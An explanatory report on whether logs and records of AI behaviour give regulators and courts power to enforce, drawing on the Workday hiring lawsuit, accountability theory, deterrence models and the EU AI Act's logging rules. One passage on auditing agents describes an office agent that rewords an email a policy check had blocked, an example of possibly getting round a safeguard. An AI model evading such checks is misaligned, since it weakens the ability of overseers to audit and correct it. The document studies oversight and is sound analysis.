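# Whether logs and records of AI behaviour give oversight bodies power to enforce

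## What counts as a record of AI behaviour, and what is enforcement power?

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems keep records of them, partly for their engineers and increasingly because a law or company policy requires it. A record is any stored account of how people built or used an AI system, or of how the system behaved. A log is a record that the system writes automatically as events happen. Supporters of record-keeping duties expect them to help oversight bodies, meaning the regulators, courts, inspectorates, evaluators and review boards to which an organisation must account for its conduct. Such a body may learn from a record what happened, but whether it can make anyone change anything depends on its legal powers.

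A California lawsuit over hiring software shows how different a record of AI behaviour can be from the power to enforce. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a finance degree, applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that use screening software from the company Workday, and alleges that all of them turned him down. He applied for one, a customer service post at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took these allegations as true, as the rules require on such a motion. The court reasoned that rejection emails in the middle of the night made an automated decision plausible, and let the main discrimination claims go forward.

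Suppose a server also holds a log entry for that night, with Mobley's application, the score the software gave it and the time. Workday and Unum would not have to do anything differently because of that entry alone. Mobley first complained to the federal employment regulator in June 2021, and by November 2026 no court had yet decided whether the software discriminates.

### Records from a system and records about it

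*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025), a study of record-keeping for algorithms, divides records into those from a system and those about it. Records from a system describe how it ran: its inputs, its outputs and the actions people took through its interface. Records about a system describe how people commissioned, built, tested and monitored it, and include risk assessments, model specifications, training data and staff manuals.

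In the hiring case, the first group would include Mobley's résumé, his score, the employer's settings and any override by a recruiter. The second would include Workday's bias tests and its reasons for choosing which résumé features to compare with a job posting. A bias test on a sample of applicants doesn't show how the software treated Mobley on a particular night. His log entry alone can't show whether older applicants tend to score lower, though thousands of such entries might.

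Some records of a system's use are logs, which software creates automatically, while others have to be entered by a person. For example, software can log that a recruiter clicked "override", but the recruiter's reason is recorded only if the recruiter types it in. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and this requirement covers the click more easily than the reason.

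### How an agent's log differs from a scoring tool's

A scoring tool takes in an application and returns a score, so one row in a table can hold nearly everything of interest: the applicant, the time, the input, the software version, the score, and what the recruiter did next.

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps and uses other software to do so. A recruiting agent might search for candidates, read their profiles, pass them to a second program for ranking and then write to those ranked highest. A single row in a log cannot record all of these steps. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, a research tool for auditing agents. TRACE stores the agent's standing instructions, the full text assembled before each call to the model, every use of a tool, and every change to the agent's memory and files. It also stores two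 model names for each run, the one the researcher requested and the one the provider reports, because the same name may not always refer to the same underlying model.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for even more from developers, including reasoning traces that cover the plans an agent rejected and the influence of the information it looked up. When several agents work together across organisations, it makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping their records coherent.

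Records need this detail because an agent's last action can look innocent or guilty depending on what came before it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office agent that looks up customer records and then sends an email. The log contains both actions but omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent reworded the message, and a human approved the second version. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell ordinary work from an attempt to get round the check.

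Nian and colleagues state this as a formal result. When a machine checks a log against a rule such as "this tool requires prior user approval", there are three possible outcomes: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the question is undecidable from the log. If the rule depends on a certain field (here, approval) and none of the relevant entries contains that field, the outcome is always "undecidable", however many events the log holds.

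Simple scoring tools have the same problem. Age discrimination is one of the central claims in the hiring case against Workday. But according to Workday's court filings of November 2026, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained contained no ages. A log with every necessary field also needs integrity (nobody has altered the entries) and completeness (no relevant event is missing).

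### Answerability and enforcement power

Research on algorithmic accountability relies heavily on a model that Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, published in 2007 for the study of European government. His paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

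In the hiring case, Workday and the employers are actors, while the court and the employment regulator are forums. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022), which adapts Bovens's model to algorithms, adds the public as a third party, here the job applicants. A log on a server is material from which somebody could make an account in Bovens's sense, but it is not yet an account. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition of accountability, and publishing the log would not be enough to achieve accountability, because nobody in particular has to read or judge what a company publishes.

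The last part of the model is contested. Bovens holds that being held to account differs from merely supplying information because sanctions are possible, even if no one ever imposes them. But he prefers the broader word "consequences", because ombudsmen (officials who investigate complaints against public bodies) often obtain redress without formal power to sanction. He counts bad publicity as a consequence, along with pressure from a parliament that has read an auditor's report.

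Kun (2025) argues in *Can AI be Accountable?* that there is no accountability without a sanction, and that the sanction should lead to an update of the AI system. Lindberg (2013), who counted well over 100 subtypes and usages of "accountability" in the literature, complains that talk of actors and forums gives new names to old ideas, and that scholars wrongly take "sanction" to mean only punishment. According to Kun, Lindberg's concept of accountability includes only sanctions for failing to answer properly.

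This disagreement is partly about the meaning of a word, but it also matters in practice. A regulator could have the power to fine a company for withholding its logs but no power to act on what they reveal. Under Lindberg's definition, that regulator has what accountability requires, though an applicant with Mobley's complaint would probably disagree.

Two narrower terms avoid the quarrel. The OECD's *Public Integrity Handbook* divides public accountability into answerability and enforcement. Answerability is the duty to explain one's conduct to an oversight body, whether or not that body can act on the answer. Enforcement power is legal authority to do something about it, and it comes in several forms:

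| Power | What the body can do | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| To compel | Demand documents, data or entry to premises | Courts and regulators; for ombudsmen and public auditors it varies by country |
| To order correction | Require a change to a system or practice, up to its withdrawal | Courts and regulators |
| To withhold permission | Refuse, suspend or withdraw a licence or approval | Licensing regulators and certification bodies |
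| To punish | Impose a fine or another penalty | Regulators and courts |

Ombudsmen and national audit offices mostly investigate and recommend, though the OECD notes that some audit offices can also enforce financial liabilities. A private evaluator that tests an AI model under contract normally has none of the four powers and gets only the access the contract grants.

One body can hold all of these powers. Article 58 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) lets a national privacy regulator order a company to hand over any information the regulator needs, and enter its premises. The regulator can also order the company to change how it processes personal data by a set date, ban the processing, impose a fine, and authorise certain uses of data where national law requires prior approval. The regulation lists fines among the "corrective" powers, but a fine differs from an order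 to correct the software because a company can pay the fine and leave the software unchanged.

The powers also depend on one another. The power to demand logs, for example, has little effect unless there is a penalty for refusing. Permission differs from the other powers because it requires the company to act first. A company that needs a licence must bring its records to the regulator, while a regulator without licensing power has to know what to ask for.

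### From event to consequence

Five steps lead from a breach to a consequence: the system records the event, somebody keeps the record, somebody asks for it, the record proves the breach, and the oversight body acts. Kun describes a similar chain and attaches a probability to each link. A person delegates a task to the AI, the forum requests an explanation, and then come response, debate, judgement, and finally sanction and update. Kun doesn't list recording and keeping as separate links, but they matter just as much here, because no forum can obtain a record that nobody made or kept.

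The Workday litigation has run into trouble at several of these points, including whether records are made and how long they are kept. Mobley's lawyers asked for data on the group membership of the people in the datasets used to check the models for bias. Workday answered that "no such data exists", and in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) the judge, in the same court, accepted the answer and denied the request. The regulator received Mobley's complaint in June 2021 and dismissed it in November 2022, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025), so any log kept for only a year could have been deleted before the regulator finished.

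The plaintiffs have had mixed results when asking for records from Workday. In the summer of 2025, the judge ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on its AI features, the trade publication HR Dive reported. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias tests and that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The ruling on applicant data was based on Workday's contract, under which customers own that data, according to the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026). The magistrate judge did order Workday to produce its own workforce filings to the government.

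More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday now argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the great majority of them. It says applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. These are one side's arguments, and a hearing is set for 9 March 2027. If Workday is right about the outcomes, an applicant cannot tell from the outside whether software was involved, and the records are the only way to find out.

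The regulator that dismissed Mobley's complaint later filed a brief supporting his lawsuit, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The brief strengthened his case, but the regulator did not use any power over Workday by filing it.

Some invented numbers make the arithmetic of the chain visible. Suppose that AI systems in some sector commit 1,000 breaches in a year. The systems record 95% of them, and half of those records survive until someone might want them. The oversight body requests 4% of the survivors. Of the records it obtains, 60% are decisive, and half of the decisive ones lead to a sanction:

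1,000 × 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.04 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 5.7

| Step | Invented rate | Breaches remaining | Sanctions if this rate alone rose to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system records the breach | 95% | 950 | 6.0 |
| The record survives | 50% | 475 | 11.4 |
| The body requests it | 4% | 19 | 142.5 |
| The record is decisive | 60% | 11.4 | 9.5 |
| The body imposes a sanction | 50% | 5.7 | 11.4 |

Perfect recording, which is what a logging law most directly demands, would raise the number of sanctions from 5.7 to 6.0, while doubling the share of surviving records requested, from 4% to 8%, would raise it to 11.4. The step with the lowest rate has the most room for improvement, and in this example that step is requesting records. A licensing regulator that demanded every surviving record before renewing a permit would in theory reach 142.5 sanctions, but it would have to examine 475 records instead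 of 19.

The multiplication is sound as long as each percentage refers only to the cases that got through the step before. It becomes unreliable when one rate changes and the others are assumed to stay the same. An oversight body probably asks first for the records that look most suspicious, so a second batch of 19 would reveal less than the first. If only 30% of that batch proved decisive, doubling the requests would yield about 8.6 sanctions rather than 11.4. A company that expects more requests may also keep its records for a shorter time or write them more cautiously. The missing 5% may not be random either, and if they include the worst breaches, perfect recording would matter more than the table suggests.

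The calculation also assumes that the number of breaches stays at 1,000, but fear of a sanction can prevent some of them. Bovens makes the same point about governments, where officials who expect a bad verdict often change their policies before anyone delivers it. If doubling the requests frightened companies into halving their breaches to 500, the body would still impose 5.7 sanctions, so a count of sanctions would not show the improvement.

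## Why do some expect records to constrain companies, and others expect only paperwork?

Scholars disagree about whether requiring companies to keep records makes them fear sanctions and so commit fewer breaches. Computer scientists and lawyers who design accountability systems mostly treat records as essential to oversight bodies. Sociologists who study how organisations comply with the law have often found that organisations kept more records without changing their conduct. Researchers who study public disclosure expect published facts to change conduct even where no official can punish anyone.

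### Records as the basis of enforcement

The standard economic account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. If Y is the income from the offence, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment in money terms, and U a function that turns money into satisfaction, then the offender expects

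EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Raising either the chance of being caught (p) or the penalty (f) lowers the expected benefit of a breach, so breaches should fall. For a company that cares only about average profit, that benefit is Y − pf, where Y is the gain from the breach, so a breach pays whenever Y exceeds pf.

Records affect p. In the invented example of 1,000 breaches and 5.7 sanctions, the chance of a sanction was 0.57% per breach. Suppose that each breach earns the company $7,000 and that the fine is $1 million:

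| Situation | Chance of a sanction | Fine | Expected penalty | Does the breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.57% | $1 million | $5,700 | Yes |
| No records, and no other evidence | 0% | Any amount | $0 | Yes |
| Perfect recording | 0.60% | $1 million | $6,000 | Yes |
| Twice as many requests, with the second batch half as revealing | 0.86% | $1 million | $8,600 | No |
| A larger fine | 0.57% | $1.5 million | $8,550 | No |

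The second row is the core of the case for records, because no fine is large enough to deter a breach that nobody can prove. Becker thought that offenders understood this. Cash in circulation rose from 5% of American consumer spending in 1929 to 8% in 1965, even though credit cards were spreading. He suggested that illegal business explained the rise, because a cash deal leaves no record. That evidence is indirect. Becker also reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of conviction deters more than the size of the punishment. If they are right, better evidence deters more than a larger fine that raises the expected penalty by the same amount.

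Computer scientists reached a similar position. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) describes an influential proposal by Weitzner and colleagues, who wanted to do more than restrict access to data. They suggested building systems in which investigators could easily trace a leak, and using existing law to punish whoever caused it.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) give the fullest version of the argument as applied to AI in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*. They borrow from English administrative law, under which judges reviewing a public body's decision mostly ask whether the process was lawful, not whether the outcome was right. Judges check whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, handed the decision to someone else, or appeared biased. They can do this even though officials have no general duty to give reasons.

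Cobbe and colleagues argue that a reviewer can treat software in much the same way, without understanding how the model works internally. The reviewer examines the factors the designers chose, the training data, the inputs for a particular decision and the outputs that a human relied on. In a hiring case, for example, a reviewer could see that the designers had used graduation year, which indicates an applicant's age, without knowing how the model weighed it. The necessary records come from twelve steps, from procurement and problem definition through training and use to audit and disclosure. They include board minutes and consultants' reports as well as logs.

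Cobbe and colleagues want records to be relevant to the body that will read them, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible, rather than to cover everything. They warn that incomplete records can misplace blame, and that a company can hide a problem by disclosing too much. They also describe "unwitting opacity", where staff don't record an organisational decision because they don't realise that anyone will need the record.

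Others in this tradition want records to cover more. Singh, Cobbe and Norval call for "decision provenance", a record of how data flows between organisations before and after a decision, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026). Joshua Kroll, in *Outlining Traceability* (2021), wants records to connect what a system did with how and why people built it.

Records alone do not give anyone the power to act. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) starts from definitions in technical standards, including one that describes traceability as the degree to which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing". The paper accepts that aim but points out that a traced record contains no assessment of whether the reason is a good one. Cobbe and colleagues adopt Bovens's model, so their framework assumes a forum that can impose consequences. One of their examples is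 an Australian who asked how software had calculated a rent subsidy and was refused because the system belonged to a third party and was protected by intellectual property rights.

Enforcement does not always require a company's own records. In the Workday case, Mobley got past the motion to dismiss by citing the times of his rejection emails, without any log from the company. An oversight body can also send test applications or question staff. A company's records are indispensable only when outsiders cannot observe the breach, which is often the case with automated decisions.

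### Records as ritual

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave a reason to expect much less from records. They argued that organisations adopt many offices, programmes and procedures because society regards them as proper, and that doing so brings legitimacy and money whether or not it helps with the work. But general rules often fit particular cases badly, and different rules conflict, so an organisation that followed all of them would work poorly. It therefore keeps the formal structure but lets daily work proceed independently of it, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. In their example, hospitals try to ignore information about cure rates.

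Inspection threatens decoupling because it would put on record the gap between an organisation's formal rules and its actual work. Meyer and Rowan infer that such organisations keep inspection to a minimum. They add that accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because doing so is more stable than checking. If they are right, the 4% request rate in the invented example could stay low even if the regulator had every power it wanted. Meyer and Rowan illustrate their propositions but do not test them. They also take no position on whether decoupling does harm overall, since staff whom outsiders trust may work conscientiously.

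Later writers applied the idea to law and auditing. Symbolic compliance means adopting the forms a law asks for, such as policies and files, without changing the conduct it aims at. In *The Audit Society*, subtitled "Rituals of Verification", the accounting scholar Michael Power described an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, as audits spread from finance to medicine, the environment, teaching and many other fields. An audit of hiring software could become such a ritual if the auditor confirmed that the employer has a procedure for overriding the software but never checked what happened to an applicant.

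The American civil rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination at work in vague terms and did not require employers to set up any particular office or procedure. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and formal evaluations, which spread until they looked like normal good management. In *When organizations rule* (2011), the sociologist Lauren Edelman, with Krieger and colleagues, found that judges then came to treat these structures as signs of compliance. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because the organisations that a law regulates end up shaping what the law means.

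Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, measured how judges' deference to employers' compliance structures, such as harassment policies, related to the results of cases. They sampled 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999, and trained law students to code how judges treated each structure. A judge deferred by using a structure as evidence against discrimination without examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it didn't. In one case, an employer's policy told staff to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The court acknowledged the flaw but still ruled for the employer, saying that "any reasonable policy will do".

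Each structure that a judge accepted by deference, without examining it, was associated with a fall of about two-thirds in the odds that the employee won anything, after controlling for features of the case. For each structure that a judge examined and found adequate, the fall was about 70%. An unexamined policy was therefore nearly as useful to an employer as one found adequate. Judges accepted almost twice as many structures by deference as they approved after scrutiny.

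Krieger and colleagues cannot say whether the policies influenced the judges or the judges cited them to justify decisions already made. But the association was just as strong in a subset of rulings where judges are not allowed to draw inferences against the employee, which makes a deliberate pretext less likely. The data stop in 1999 and cover only employment cases, but an AI company's bias tests and risk assessments are the same kind of evidence, and a court could accept them just as uncritically.

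Privacy law is an example closer to AI. Waldman (2020) interviewed engineers and privacy staff for *Privacy Law's False Promise* and argued that paper trails were replacing protection. A former Google employee recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, had ordered Google to obtain regular assessments of its privacy programme from a qualified, independent assessor. Waldman read the first report and found that it repeated the wording of the order and cited Google's own answers as evidence. Waldman had only a redacted copy, so the missing parts may have contained other evidence.

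The Google case fits the theory of ritual, but it weakens the common claim that records become ritual because no binding obligation backs them. The FTC's order was binding, and by Waldman's account a company that broke such an order risked penalties of up to $16,000 per violation. But nobody in the process checked Google's statements against its conduct.

Records can also fail when everyone is sincere. In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that people wrongly assume that seeing a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. But they partly agree with the supporters of records. Cobbe and colleagues quote the article in support of their own view, because it recommends looking across a whole system of people and code instead of inside one part.

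The theory of ritual has more trouble explaining cases where compliance structures work. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which agreements with the government increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training did little. The agreements set goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities, and employers were accountable for them. Waldman concedes that compliance structures help when companies take them seriously. Power later modelled how audit trails spread, and concluded in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019) that auditing does not inherently subvert an organisation's values and may enhance them. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's work, lists as an open question when symbolic structures become effective.

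The theory risks becoming unfalsifiable if anyone can call a structure "symbolic" after it fails and "substantive" after it succeeds. Meyer and Rowan specify one condition in advance: ritual flourishes where outsiders find it hard to judge the output. They write that a customer or a government can inspect and discredit a car more easily than a high school graduate. By that standard, an AI agent that deletes a customer's files is easy to judge, like the car, while a hiring score is harder, like the graduate, because nobody knows how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

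The evidence that companies produce only paperwork also comes mostly from policies, offices and assessments, which describe what an organisation intends, whereas a log records what a system did. Companies can keep useless logs, but a complete log of scores and rejections is harder to reduce to a formality than a policy is, provided that someone reads it.

### Publicity and self-correction

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil make the best-known case for change without formal sanctions in *Full Disclosure* (2007). Under what they call targeted transparency, a law requires organisations to publish standardised facts about a specific product or practice. People use the facts in choices they already make, and the organisation notices and improves. For example, some diners see a poor hygiene grade in a restaurant window and go elsewhere, so the owner cleans the kitchen. In Becker's terms,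 the lost custom is a penalty, even though no official imposed it.

Records can help a company correct itself even if no one outside reads them. A company that doesn't know its software is rejecting older applicants isn't weighing a gain against a risk, as Becker's offender does. Its engineers might find the fault in their own logs and fix it. Much of the harm from AI is presumably accidental in this way, and in such cases a record can prevent a breach that a fine would only punish afterwards.

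Both mechanisms depend on who reads the record and what they can do next. *Transparent to whom* concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. A diner can choose another restaurant, but Mobley kept encountering the same company's software at different employers. Cobbe and colleagues argue that people often have little real choice about submitting to automated decisions, and they doubt that the public should have to evaluate the models. Investors or journalists may have more leverage, and some disclosure laws rely on them. For example, an American rule requires mining companies to report safety violations in their financial filings.

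A company also can't publish applicants' individual records without exposing their private lives, so it publishes a summary, as New York City requires for audits of hiring software. Readers must then trust whoever wrote it.

Even with logs, a company needs a motive to correct its own faults. Engineers will probably fix a fault that annoys customers or crashes the system, but managers may leave one alone if it saves money and harms only strangers. Meyer and Rowan would add that organisations often avoid collecting data that would embarrass them.

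### Where the predictions differ

In their strict forms, the arguments lead to different expectations about the same events:

| Event | If enforcement rests on records | If records become ritual | If publicity or self-correction works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law requires better logs, and a regulator with power to fine inspects as before | Breaches fall, because each is easier to prove | Files improve and conduct stays the same | Accidental faults decline; deliberate breaches continue until someone publishes the facts |
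| Companies must publish clear results, but nobody can fine them | Conduct stays the same | Companies publish stock phrases and conduct stays the same | Conduct improves where readers can take their business elsewhere |
| Only a company's own engineers see its logs | Conduct stays the same | Managers avoid looking, and conduct stays the same | Accidental faults decline, but profitable ones remain |
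| A government repeals a logging duty and leaves the regulator's other powers intact | Sanctions become rare and breaches rise | Costs fall and conduct stays the same | Conduct worsens only if companies stop publishing or reading the facts |

Testing which expectation is right requires a measure of conduct from outside the company, such as road deaths for a logging rule in trucking, or matched test applications for hiring software. The company's own records are not enough, because better logs reveal breaches that nobody noticed before, so the number of recorded breaches can rise while the actual number falls. A company that has learned to produce clean files will record fewer breaches even as it commits more.

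## Which AI laws require records, and what may authorities do with them?

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI systems as products. Whoever sells one must show that it meets certain requirements, and national inspectors can take unsafe ones off the market. The strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those used for a purpose the Act lists, such as hiring or credit, or in a regulated product, such as a medical device. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If Derek Mobley had applied for jobs in Europe, Workday would have been the provider and each employer a deployer.

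A shorter set of rules covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models can perform many tasks, and other companies build them into their products. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2026, more than a year before any high-risk system has to keep a log.

### What a high-risk system must log

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires every high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks to people or substantial modifications of the system, help the provider monitor the system after selling it, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

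For most systems, the article does not list the fields that logs must contain, so the provider of a hiring tool has to work out whether an applicant's score, the model version or a recruiter's override is relevant to those purposes. Technical standards should eventually specify such details, but they are late.

Only remote biometric identification gets a list. The term means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a police database. The log of such a system must record at least:

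- when each use began and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input, such as a face image, for which the search produced a match
- the people who verified the result

Even this list has gaps. It covers inputs only where the search found a match, so an inspector who has only these records can't tell whom the system missed. It includes the names of the people who checked a match but not what they decided, so the inspector can't count false alarms either.

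A hiring log may contain less than that. In the Workday case the plaintiffs' expert had no ages to analyse, and a European provider might leave ages out of its logs too. An authority could object that identifying risks is one of the purposes of logging in Article 12, and that a log without ages is useless for identifying a risk of age discrimination. The article supports that objection but does not settle the question. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, lets deployers as well as providers process sensitive personal data where they strictly need it to detect bias, but doesn't require anyone to log it.

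### When the duties begin, and which systems escape them

The AI Act's logging duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force six days earlier, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's reasons for the delay included late standards and the slow designation of national authorities.

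Many systems already on sale by those dates will not have to meet the duties. Under the amended Article 111, the Act's high-risk rules apply to an older system only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. According to the Omnibus, the date of the first sale in the EU also counts for every later copy of the same type and model. Suppose a company sells its hiring tool to its first European customer in November 2027. It could sell the same tool to a new customer in 2030, and neither the company nor the new customer would have to keep a log under the Act. The exemption is not permanent for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

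The exemption's effect will depend on what counts as a significant change. Companies update online software often, and a provider with a tool on the market in 2027 has a reason to describe each update as minor.

Providers can also take a system out of the high-risk category if they conclude that it poses no significant risk, even though its use is on the list. They have to write down that assessment before selling the system, and authorities can ask to see it. The assessment may then be the only record that the Act guarantees.

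### Six months for logs, ten years for documents

The EU AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, requires providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) to keep logs for at least six months. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

Six months is the minimum, and both articles call for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. An authority could argue that logs from hiring systems should be kept longer, because rejected applicants may take months to suspect discrimination. But other EU and national laws take precedence over both articles where they differ, particularly data protection laws, which generally require companies to delete personal data they no longer need. A company that deletes its logs after six months can say that it kept them for the only specific period the Act sets.

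Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical documentation, quality management files and formal declaration of compliance for ten years after the system goes on the market. The Act therefore preserves records about a system twenty times as long as records from it, such as logs, to use a distinction from Chappidi and colleagues' study of record-keeping. Because the ten years start when the system goes on the market, a system may outlast them. In its eleventh year, the deployer must still have last month's logs, but the provider may have thrown away the documents that explain how to interpret them.

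Both logging duties apply only "to the extent" that the company controls the logs. A European provider could write contracts like Workday's, which give customers ownership of the applicant data, and argue that it controls no logs. The articles leave unclear whether a company controls a log that it stores on its servers but has promised a customer not to use. If the company doesn't control the log, the employer has to keep it, and an authority that wants to compare applicants across employers must ask each employer separately.

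### Who may demand the records

Each EU country designates market surveillance authorities to enforce the Act's rules on AI systems. The financial supervisor normally fills this role for banks, and the data protection authority or a similarly independent body fills it for police use of biometric systems.

Under Article 21, a provider that receives a "reasoned request" must give the authority whatever it needs to check that a high-risk system complies, along with access to the logs the provider controls. The authority therefore has to explain what it wants and why, but it doesn't have to prove a breach first.

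Article 74 also gives the authority full access to the provider's documentation and to the data sets used to train, validate and test the system, where the authority needs them for its work. It can get this access remotely, for instance through a software interface. To get the source code, the authority must show that it needs the code to assess whether the system complies, and that tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents have failed or proved insufficient. This restriction on source code would hardly hinder the kind of review that Cobbe and colleagues propose.

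Equality bodies and other public defenders of fundamental rights can also obtain the documentation the Act requires. They could previously ask a company for it directly, as long as they told the market surveillance authority. Since the Omnibus amended Article 77, requests under the Act go to that authority instead, which must obtain the material from the company if it doesn't already have it. But these bodies can now ask for "any information" as well as documentation, in machine-readable form, and they keep any powers other laws give them to approach companies directly. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone's rights were violated, an equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system.

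Article 26 gives deployers a general duty to cooperate with authorities. Police forces that use facial recognition on recorded footage must note each use in the case file and show that record to the authorities on request, except for sensitive operational details. Even without a request, deployers must report serious incidents immediately. A deployer that has reason to think a system endangers people must also stop using it and inform the authority.

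None of these articles lets a rejected applicant see the log. Employers must tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to make or help make a decision about them, and a separate article gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions. Anyone who suspects a breach can also complain to a market surveillance authority, and the European Commission expects such complaints to be essential to enforcement.

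### What moved to Brussels in 2026

The Omnibus also made the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, solely responsible for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those in the largest online platforms and search engines. The exceptions for systems built on a company's own model include AI in regulated products, AI in critical infrastructure, and systems that police or banks provide.

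If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on one of its own models, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, but an unrelated employer that used the tool would still answer to its national authority. To get both companies' logs on one rejected applicant, an investigator would need the AI Office to request OpenAI's and the national authority to request the employer's. If a smaller firm built the tool on OpenAI's model, the national authority would supervise both the firm and the employer.

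The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office all the powers of a national market surveillance authority. A company may ignore a "simple request" for information, but it risks a fine if it gives a false or misleading answer. A request "by decision" is binding. Inspectors can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with a judge's permission where national law requires it. The AI Office can also order a company to explain its system and to keep all data and documents needed to check compliance.

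The power to order retention could be the most important of these powers in a dispute over logs. The Omnibus lists it as a power beyond those of a market surveillance authority, which implies that national authorities have no equivalent under the Act, though national procedural law may give them one.

### What an authority can order

Under Article 79, an authority that has "sufficient reason" to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates whether the system complies with the whole Act. If it doesn't, the authority must require the company to correct the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it from customers within at most 15 working days. The company must do this for every affected system it has put on the EU market.

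If the company fails to act, the authority must restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the system in its own country and notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified under the Act, and the other countries must take appropriate steps of their own. One national authority can therefore start a process that removes a hiring tool from the whole European market.

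The process is weakest at the start, because an authority needs a reason to suspect a risk before it evaluates anything. That reason will often have to come from someone who hasn't seen the logs, such as a rejected applicant.

Article 83 gives authorities a quicker way to act on formal faults, such as unavailable technical documentation, a missing safety mark or a missing registration. The authority must tell the provider to correct the fault and, if it persists, must restrict the system or have it withdrawn. The authority doesn't have to show that anyone was at risk. The article's list of faults doesn't include missing logs, so an authority that finds no logs has to seek a fine or use the longer procedure in Article 79.

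### Which fine follows a refusal to show the logs?

A provider that refuses to let the national authority see the logs it has kept breaches Article 21, which requires it to give access. But Article 99, which sets the fines, doesn't mention Article 21.

Article 99 of the EU AI Act sets three levels of fine. The highest, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, is for banned practices. The middle level, up to €15 million or 3%, is for breaching any of a list of named articles. The lowest, up to €7.5 million or 1%, is for giving an authority "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a request. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small businesses.

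The authority's best argument for the middle level relies on Article 16, which is on the list. That article requires providers to keep their logs, which this provider has done. It also requires them to demonstrate, on a reasoned request, that the system meets the Act's technical requirements, which include logging. The authority could argue that a provider that withholds its logs has not demonstrated this. The provider could respond with its technical documentation and a sample log, and claim that these prove compliance without the entries about a particular applicant. The authority would probably have the better case if it wanted to know whether the system keeps logs at all, but its case would be weaker if it wanted to know what happened to one person, which is the more likely reason for asking.

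The lowest level of fine covers giving incomplete information, so it may not cover a refusal. A provider that deletes the embarrassing rows and hands over the rest has clearly given incomplete information, but one that sends nothing has arguably given no information at all, and its lawyers would say that the provision doesn't apply.

National law may fill the gap. Article 99 also requires member states to set penalties, and the Omnibus strengthened this requirement to cover "any infringement" of the Act and expressly mention administrative fines. Each country should therefore have some penalty for breaching Article 21, but the Act doesn't set the amount.

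The law is clearer for an employer that refuses, because its duty to cooperate as a deployer is in Article 26, which is one of the articles listed in the middle level. Two companies could therefore hold copies of the same log and refuse the same authority, but only the deployer would clearly risk the €15 million fine.

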